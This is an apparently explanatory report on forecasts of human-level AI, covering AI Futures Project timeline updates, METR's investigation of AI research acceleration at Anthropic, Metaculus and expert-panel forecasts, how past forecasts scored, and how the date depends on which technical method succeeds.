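Some indirect evidence supports the middle row. Anthropic has said that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Kwa argues in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift of more than 2 for the company's researchers.

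The other new method uses the revenue of AI companies. The team had tried a cruder version in December 2025, when leading AI companies had about $20 billion in annual revenue, which was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Companies report revenue more reliably than engineers report their own productivity, but nobody knows how much revenue would show that human-level AI had arrived.

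With Kokotajlo's inputs, the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates for the AC, which he and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be better evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without knowing the others' results.

### How the medians moved

The AI Futures Project has published several revisions of its forecast, so readers can see how much of each change came from new evidence. In April 2025 its model put a "superhuman coder", an earlier version of the AC milestone, in 2027 or 2028. Eli Lifland distrusted the model and gave 2030 as his own median. The new model of December 2025 moved the date three to five years later. The project says its members learned more from better modelling than from new data. In particular, they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

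From then on, the medians for the AC moved earlier:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cite strong results from new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and the faster trend in Time Horizon 1.1 as reasons for the April change. They had previously thought the horizon was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo revised this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Part of the faster trend came from METR's new tasks rather than from the new models, as the previous figures showed.

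Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, this brings his forecast forward by about six months, or a third of the change in his median. The new figure is his judgement of how hard the goal is, prompted by evidence but not derived from a measurement. Lifland's median moved about as far without that revision.

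In August the main change was to the model, which now included uplift and revenue. The team described its medians as only slightly earlier, although Kokotajlo's had moved by about seven months. The three co-authors still disagreed strongly about how late the AC might arrive:

| Forecaster | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Halstead | 2027 | 2029 | 2050 |
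| Lifland | 2027 | 2030 | 2070 |

They use the same model, and their 10% dates are within five months of one another, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The forecasts changed much more in November, after METR published an investigation of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and improvements in algorithms, and surveys of how much employees thought AI was helping them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the findings at length.

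METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

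METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers this figure very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and it does little research entirely by itself. In informal polls, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence, partly because they took little effort to give and because faster employees don't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

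METR warns that progress in its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 30% higher than the one METR used, the measured acceleration would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work. But METR might have underestimated the acceleration if further automation is already speeding up progress.

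Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included the analysis of what might slow progress down and a detailed description of the data METR received. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and explain where they depended on missing evidence. METR found no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

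Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement published in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR still criticised Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

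METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. With only the public models, Mowshowitz writes, someone could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

### The update of 10 November

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of an increase of 0.9. An acceleration of this size is a much larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips, which AI assistance does not multiply in the same way.

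Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, their model put the probability of so large an acceleration by November 2026 below 4%. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median was around 2030. Everyone on the team now thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They name METR's report as the largest single reason, so new data caused most of this revision.

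They still needed a way to turn the data into a date, and tried several:

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
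| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The last method takes simulations with many different inputs and keeps only those that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. This is reasonable if the model is sound and an unlikely outcome has occurred. But if the acceleration was unexpected because the model is wrong, the few simulations that happen to match it may predict later progress poorly. When the team also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the forecast date moved later. The team considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

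The other rows rely heavily on data about one company, so they are not independent confirmation either. The update came out five days after METR's report, with a warning that it might contain modelling errors. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people now treat 2027 as the expected date when it is only a realistic possibility, and notes that small differences in acceleration can change the dates a lot.

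### From AI research to every human task

The definitions of the AC and SAR don't name a method, but the forecasts rest on evidence about language models, because every measurement behind these dates comes from language-model agents and the companies that build them.

The milestones also cover a small part of human work. In 2025, Second Thoughts defined AGI as AI able to replace most workers and argued that METR's trend had little to do with it. It also argued that the trend was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since become steeper, which weakens the second claim more than the first.

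METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in time horizons for other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, but the starting points were very different and the data were often less reliable than for software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundredth of its horizon in software and grows at the same rate, that occupation is 6.6 doublings behind, which is about 27 months at four months per doubling or 47 months at seven. A thousandfold difference means a lag of 40 to 70 months.

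The AI Futures Project expects the lag to shrink once a SAR exists, because automated researchers could quickly improve AI in other fields. Its model therefore also gives dates for TED-AI, but the team calls the step from AI research to general ability "very rough". Researchers can test a new way of writing code in minutes but may need months to find out whether a machine can care for patients or repair a roof. TED-AI excludes manual work, so even a forecaster who accepts all of the team's dates needs separate evidence about robots to forecast HLMI as AI Impacts defines it.

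## Forecasting platforms, expert panels and how forecasts have scored

The AI Futures Project forecasts events inside AI companies, and outsiders may never agree on when such events have happened. Forecasting platforms have to score their forecasts, so they need events that outsiders can verify. Metaculus's questions about general AI therefore come with checklists for deciding whether the event has happened. Anyone can enter a probability distribution over dates on the site and revise it at any time. Metaculus combines the entries into a community forecast and awards forecasters points for accuracy once a question resolves.

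### Two checklists for general AI

Metaculus has had two main questions about general AI since 2020. The easier one concerns the first "weakly general" AI. For an early version of it, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the question's author chose four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. The harder one concerns the "first general AI system", and its tests only have to be ones that some people could pass. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces most of the harder list, and a copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes the programming test.

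| Type of test | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects |
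| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Learning or handiwork | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions that people can read |

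Manifold's wording also requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject, so one weak subject would be enough to fail.

Both checklists require a single "unified" piece of software, integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it is doing in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A collection of specialised programs would fail, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues allowed one in some versions of their survey. Two of the easier tests are also meant for a machine that learns. The early wording of the SAT test allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and a program with the route through *Montezuma's Revenge* written in by hand would not have learned the game. Neither checklist names a method, and Metaculus leaves the role of deep learning to a separate question. A brain emulation could qualify, since it would be software.

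Only the model car test requires a robot body, so an AI that could do every office job but could not control a robot's hands would fail the harder list. Neither list includes running a project for a month, treating a patient or managing a difficult colleague, so a machine could pass all eight tests and still be far from HLMI as AI Impacts defines it.

A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is enough to resolve the easier question. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. Manifold lists the same three ways to resolve the harder question. The easier question resolves to the date when someone first described the system publicly, which could be well before anyone notices that it qualifies.

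### How one video game can hold up the date

A system has to pass every test on a list, so the hardest test determines the date. If a forecaster is 95% sure that a system will pass each of three tests by 2028, but only 40% sure about the fourth, her probability for the whole list cannot be above 40%.

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had passed three of the four easier tests, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, which left only *Montezuma's Revenge*. Three models that pass one test each do not strictly count as a unified system, though a later model could probably repeat all three results. GPT-4 may also have seen more than ten SAT exams during training. The Loebner silver medal is an awkward standard too, since Metaculus' *When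 will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as ambiguous in March 2025.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, argues that AI had met the question's criteria "in spirit" by 2020. GPT-3 could write and Agent57, a DeepMind program, could play Atari games, but no single system did both. AI companies have little commercial reason to teach a general-purpose model a 1984 game in under 100 hours of play, so the date on Metaculus depends partly on whether anyone chooses to do it.

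In early 2020 the community forecast put weakly general AI in about 2051. By July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median was January 2026, as Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) noted. That date has passed and the question is still open. The medians for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) then moved as follows:

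| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI moved nearly 14 months later. Only 11 months had passed, so forecasters expected a slightly longer wait than before, even though the systems METR measured had improved greatly. This would make sense if the video game was the main obstacle, because progress in software engineering does not necessarily help a system pass that test. Forecasters may also have been correcting earlier overconfidence.

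By late October 2026 the Metaculus medians had moved earlier again, by about ten months for weakly general AI and 27 months for the first general AI. The middle half of the pooled forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the first general AI. Since 23 September had already passed, either the community gave at least a 25% chance that a system qualifying as weakly general AI was already public, or some forecasters had not updated their old forecasts.

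### A tournament and a standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its participants instead of letting anyone join. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the superforecasters' views on compute discussed earlier with Cotra's model. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, but the institute's later publications give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants forecast and discussed the questions in four stages, with incentives for accurate predictions and persuasive written arguments. The questions covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI.

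In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will survey the same people regularly for three years. Its early members included 119 people working on AI policy, 68 economists and 60 superforecasters, along with computer scientists and people from the AI industry. About 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts contributed about as much to the variation in forecasts as each expert's own uncertainty did.

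In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

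The institute's summary gives the two-part definition for the question itself, but a footnote describes a different standard, the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The two-part definition excludes physical work, which AI Impacts includes in HLMI, and allows the machine to cost more than a worker. But it requires a product that customers can buy, so a system that a company keeps to itself would not count.

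The institute asked only indirectly when such a system would exist. It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

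To get a rough unconditional forecast, we can multiply by the 80%. The experts' probability by 2050 is then

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The experts gave the condition an 80% chance of being met, so their overall probability of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. This date is approximate because it comes from multiplying two group medians, but quoting 2050 as the experts' 50% year for AGI ignores the 20% chance that the condition isn't met.

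The same survey asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave 24% to level 9, which includes the invention of agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. Together these give a 35% chance of something like transformative AI by 2040, compared with about 20% for agreement on AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because the 35% is based on means and the 20% on medians. The rest would make sense if AI can transform society before it outperforms professionals in every office job, or before most of the panel agrees that it has.

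### A share of votes or a probability

Answers to a question about the panel's future opinion need careful reporting. In its first survey, in 2025, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress. In November 2025 the institute reported these percentages as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

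A forum post from that month, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Two invented panellists show how the same problem arises in LEAP:

- Eva is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. She answers 23% and gives rapid progress no chance at all.
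- Femi gives rapid progress a 21% chance. If it happens, he expects 90% of the panel to choose it, and if not, 5%. His average expectation is 0.21 × 90% + 0.79 × 5% ≈ 23%.

Their answers are identical, so nobody can recover their probabilities from them.

The post also criticised the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. At the time, Metaculus forecasters did not expect robots that could do such chores until mid-2032. A panellist who expected AI to stall could pick "slow" as the nearest match, but the options might have given her the impression that a stall was impossible.

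One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the panellists could understand what "best matching" meant, and that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. He defended treating the answers as probabilities, saying that other researchers had used predictions about a group's later judgement in the same way. But he agreed that the report should have included the "best matching" qualification. By 2 December, after further criticism from the blogger titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute had rewritten the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to judge the rapid scenario closest. It made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*.

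The correction fixed the reporting but did not test whether different scenarios would have produced different answers. The author who replied said that LEAP includes experiments on framing and that the institute would publish more about them. The 2026 question about AGI avoids the reporting problem because it asks directly for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

### Forecasts beside outcomes

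By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

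| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam-style questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Metaculus forecasters made the same kind of mistake in an earlier contest. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that they underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of publications. About 70% of the final predictions beat a maximally uncertain guess. Their average log score, which rewards a forecaster for putting more probability on the true answer, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. AI was therefore harder to forecast than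 the usual Metaculus subjects, even a short time ahead.

LEAP's first forecasts had similar results. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, set them against what had happened by October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, includes his own predictions, which were bolder than most:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
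|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert), 3.5 hours (median superforecaster), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
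| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

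The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon are also hard to reconcile. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the 2026 survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours around September 2027. Yet the median expert gave 2030 as the year when AI would succeed on 80% of tasks that take eight hours or more, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. Including tasks longer than eight hours would make this milestone somewhat harder to reach. Some experts may also expect progress to slow, and others may not have compared their two answers.

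The AI Impacts surveys contain longer-range forecasts of narrow tasks, some of which were too late and others too early. In 2016 the pooled forecast gave an even chance that AI would be able to write a good high-school essay by 2026. Language models could arguably do this by 2023. It also gave an even chance that a robot would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could by then.

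The largest forecasting error will be in mathematics if a recent claim holds up. In the December 2024 round, researchers' median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially with one, by 2040, Murphy and colleagues report. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not formally validated it and may take several years to do so, so nobody can score these forecasts yet. Todd also counts hundreds of other open problems that OpenAI claimed in October to have solved.

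The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, AI 2027. In an August 2026 update cited by Todd, Lifland and colleagues estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed two years after its April 2025 publication would arrive after 27 to 34 months, between July 2027 and February 2028. Revenue has been higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026; Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario described the team's single most likely course of events, which was faster than its median forecast, so a pace somewhat below 100% does not by itself mean the forecast failed.

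### Which groups did best

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over the past 18 months. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that something a company leader expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

A different selection of forecasts makes the leaders look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had given a final verdict on five predictions by September 2026, and four had missed. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The only success was the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The site lists the "loudest" claims, which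 are probably more extreme than a typical forecast, and counts a late arrival as a miss, whereas Todd gives credit to forecasts that were only a little early. Neither collection is a random sample, and five verdicts are too few to rank anybody.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. At an early stage, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the same rate of growth would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

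His comparison also shows that most cautious forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### From benchmarks to general ability

The record is good evidence that many forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks that AI companies can measure and work to improve. It is much weaker evidence about human-level AI, because a machine that can do every task must also do the ones AI takes longest to master. Predicting MATH scores perfectly, for example, would be little help in predicting when a robot will be able to wire a house.

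The benchmark errors are not independent either, so a dozen of them may provide little more information than one. Much of the recent progress came from the same change in how companies train their models, and anyone who failed to foresee its effect would have given dates that were too late for mathematics, programming and time horizons.

We also can't work out from the record how far to move a long-range date. In August 2025 Todd predicted that FrontierMath scores would reach 97% in 2030, and they reached 94% about 13 months later. If his forecast was for the end of 2030, he expected the wait to be about five times as long as it was. If the 24 years that LEAP's experts expected to wait for AGI were also five times too long, AGI would arrive in about 2031. But a similar correction based on the laundry forecast would move the date later, and we have no good reason to prefer either correction.

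80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* raises a related doubt, that superforecasters' skill at near-term questions may not carry over to a new kind of event decades away. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers some support for this, since the institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the long-term risks.

Studies of old technology forecasts are a better guide to accuracy over decades. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed predictions that military writers made in the 1990s about technology in 2020. They judged the predictions quite accurate overall. Those about acquiring and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons. Richard Albright found a similar difference in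 2002, when he reviewed the hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, writing in 1967, expected by 2000. About 80% of those in computing and communications had arrived on time, compared with less than half in the other fields.

These results give some reason to trust long-range forecasts about software more than those about robots. However, most of the predictions in both studies were about particular devices or abilities, and several of the computing forecasts could rely on a steady fall in chip prices. Old forecasts of when one technology would be able to replace every other way of doing a job would be more comparable to forecasts of human-level AI, but no one has yet assembled a set large enough to score.

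## Does the date depend on which method succeeds?

Nearly all the recent measurements come from language models, but any machine that could do the work would meet most forecasting targets. To get a date from these measurements, a forecaster also needs to estimate how likely current methods are to be enough and, if they are not, how long people would take to find something better.

### Adding up the routes

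Call the chance that current methods suffice w. The chance of human-level AI by year T is then

P(by T) = w × P(by T if they suffice) + (1 − w) × P(by T if they do not).

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if current methods suffice and a 20% chance if they don't. The second column of the table gives her overall forecast for three values of w, and the last two columns show what she would get by making a common mistake:

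| w | Chance of arrival by 2035 | Counting current methods only | Quoting the 80% as the whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 74% | 72% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 16% | 80% |

People who count only the methods they can describe give every other method zero probability, often without noticing. People who quote a date for language models as the date for AI make the opposite mistake. Neither mistake changes the forecast much when w is 0.9. When w is 0.2, counting only current methods halves the forecast, and quoting the 80% makes it two and a half times too high. Readers can make either mistake with a model of a single route, such as Cotra's biological anchors.

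The date depends on the method only to the extent that the 80% and 20% figures differ. In this example, a ten-point change in w moves the 2035 forecast by six points. If both figures were 60%, the forecast would be 60% for any value of w, so the argument about whether language models can reach human level would not affect the date.

There may also be several routes. Suppose larger language models, models trained on video and an algorithm based on the brain each have a 20% chance of reaching human level by a given year. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

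1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

A fourth route that nobody has thought of yet, with the same 20% chance, would raise this to 59%.

Independence is a generous assumption, though, because all these routes compete for the same chips, investors and researchers. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a shared setback that stops all three, such as a collapse in AI investment, and that otherwise each has a 40% chance. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

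0.5 × (1 − 0.6³) ≈ 39%.

If all three routes were certain to succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds would be only 20%. A forecaster who lists many routes should therefore also ask what could stop all of them.

### How likely are current methods to be enough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers, published a report on the future of its field that included a survey of 475 people. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

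AAAI (2025) reports that about two thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students. Only slightly more than 55% answered the questions about reasoning, so fewer than 475 may have answered the one about general intelligence. Of those who did answer on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, which means using explicit statements and rules. Many of these researchers therefore seem to think that current AI lacks an old method rather than an unknown one.

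The panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), so the respondents had not seen the systems of late 2025 and 2026. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, only a slight majority thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. But different people answered a different question, so we can't tell whether researchers have changed their minds.

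A Metaculus forecast seems to point the other way. Barnett (2020) asked forecasters, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, and by November 2025 the community forecast of 274 people was 95%. Some disagreed strongly. When the question had 267 forecasters, the median was also 95%, but the mean was 84.8%. For example, those figures would result if 88% of forecasters said 95% and the other 12% said 10%.

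The two results are compatible because deep learning is a much broader category than "current approaches". It covers almost any system that learns by training a neural network with many layers, including designs that nobody has invented yet. An invented forecaster, Gita, shows how somebody could agree with both majorities. She divides her probability for the first AGI as follows:

| How the first AGI is built | Gita's probability |
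|---|---|
| By scaling up current approaches | 25% |
| By deep learning with an important new idea | 70% |
| By something other than deep learning | 5% |

Gita would tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to succeed and tell Metaculus that there is a 95% chance the first AGI will be based on deep learning. Neither answer indicates when she expects AGI.

The AAAI figure is also a share of people, whereas w is a probability. It would be wrong to conclude from the 76% that current methods have a 24% chance of sufficing, for the same reason that LEAP's predicted votes were not probabilities. If the doubters meant 5% on average and everybody else meant 50%, the average value of w would be

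0.76 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.5 ≈ 16%.

If the doubters meant 30% and everybody else meant 60%, the average would be 37%. With the 80% and 20% used above, the two averages give a 29% or a 42% chance of human-level AI by 2035. AAAI could have avoided the problem by asking for a percentage. The Metaculus forecast is a probability, but it covers the broader event, so it sets only a rough upper limit on w.

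### Would a new approach take long?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known critic of the current approach. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up AMI. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes a talk in Paris in September 2026 where he repeated the argument. Instead of predicting the next word, his Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) is meant to build an internal picture of its surroundings and anticipate how they will change.

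LeCun gives language models almost no chance of reaching human-level AI, yet his date could be close to that of someone who thinks they will succeed. Sarma and colleagues quote his October 2024 estimate that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", although he added that it could take much longer. Others who doubt current methods expect a longer wait. Sarma and colleagues associate the view that deep learning needs some targeted improvements with dates in the 2030s and 2040s, and the view that it needs more radical changes with the 2050s or later.

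The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) gives a much more confident forecast, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. It mainly argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience. AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice to reach the top league of *StarCraft II*, in addition to learning from records of human games. Even a person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

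The post argues that more computation cannot make up the difference. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Ord calculated that increasing this training by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world now generates. There is also too little data on many kinds of work. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for example, and nobody publishes transcripts of most business negotiations.

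These are serious reasons to doubt that scaling will be enough, but they don't support a figure as low as 1 in 1,000. The overall chance can be that low only if the chance that somebody discovers and develops a sufficient new method by 2032 is about that low too. But the post says of one missing ability, learning from video, that "we have no idea when it will be solved". Even the lowest first-trial probability in Davidson's range, 1/1000 a year, gives AGI about a 0.65% chance of arriving from 2026 through 2032, after accounting for the failures since 1956. That is more than six times the post's upper limit, without using any evidence of recent progress.

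Scott Alexander makes the opposite argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that language models will fall short, and asks how long the next big idea would take. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to 2017. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a while will probably last about as long again. By this rule, an idea as important as the transformer would arrive about nine years from now, and one as important as deep learning about sixteen years from now.

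Alexander also gives each idea about a 25% chance of arriving much sooner, within three and five years respectively. His figures fit a simple formula. If t years have passed since the last such idea, the chance of another within s years is

s / (t + s).

Counting from 2026, this gives:

| Importance of the idea needed | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| As important as the transformer | 4/13 ≈ 31% | 9/18 = 50% |
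| As important as deep learning | 4/20 = 20% | 9/25 = 36% |

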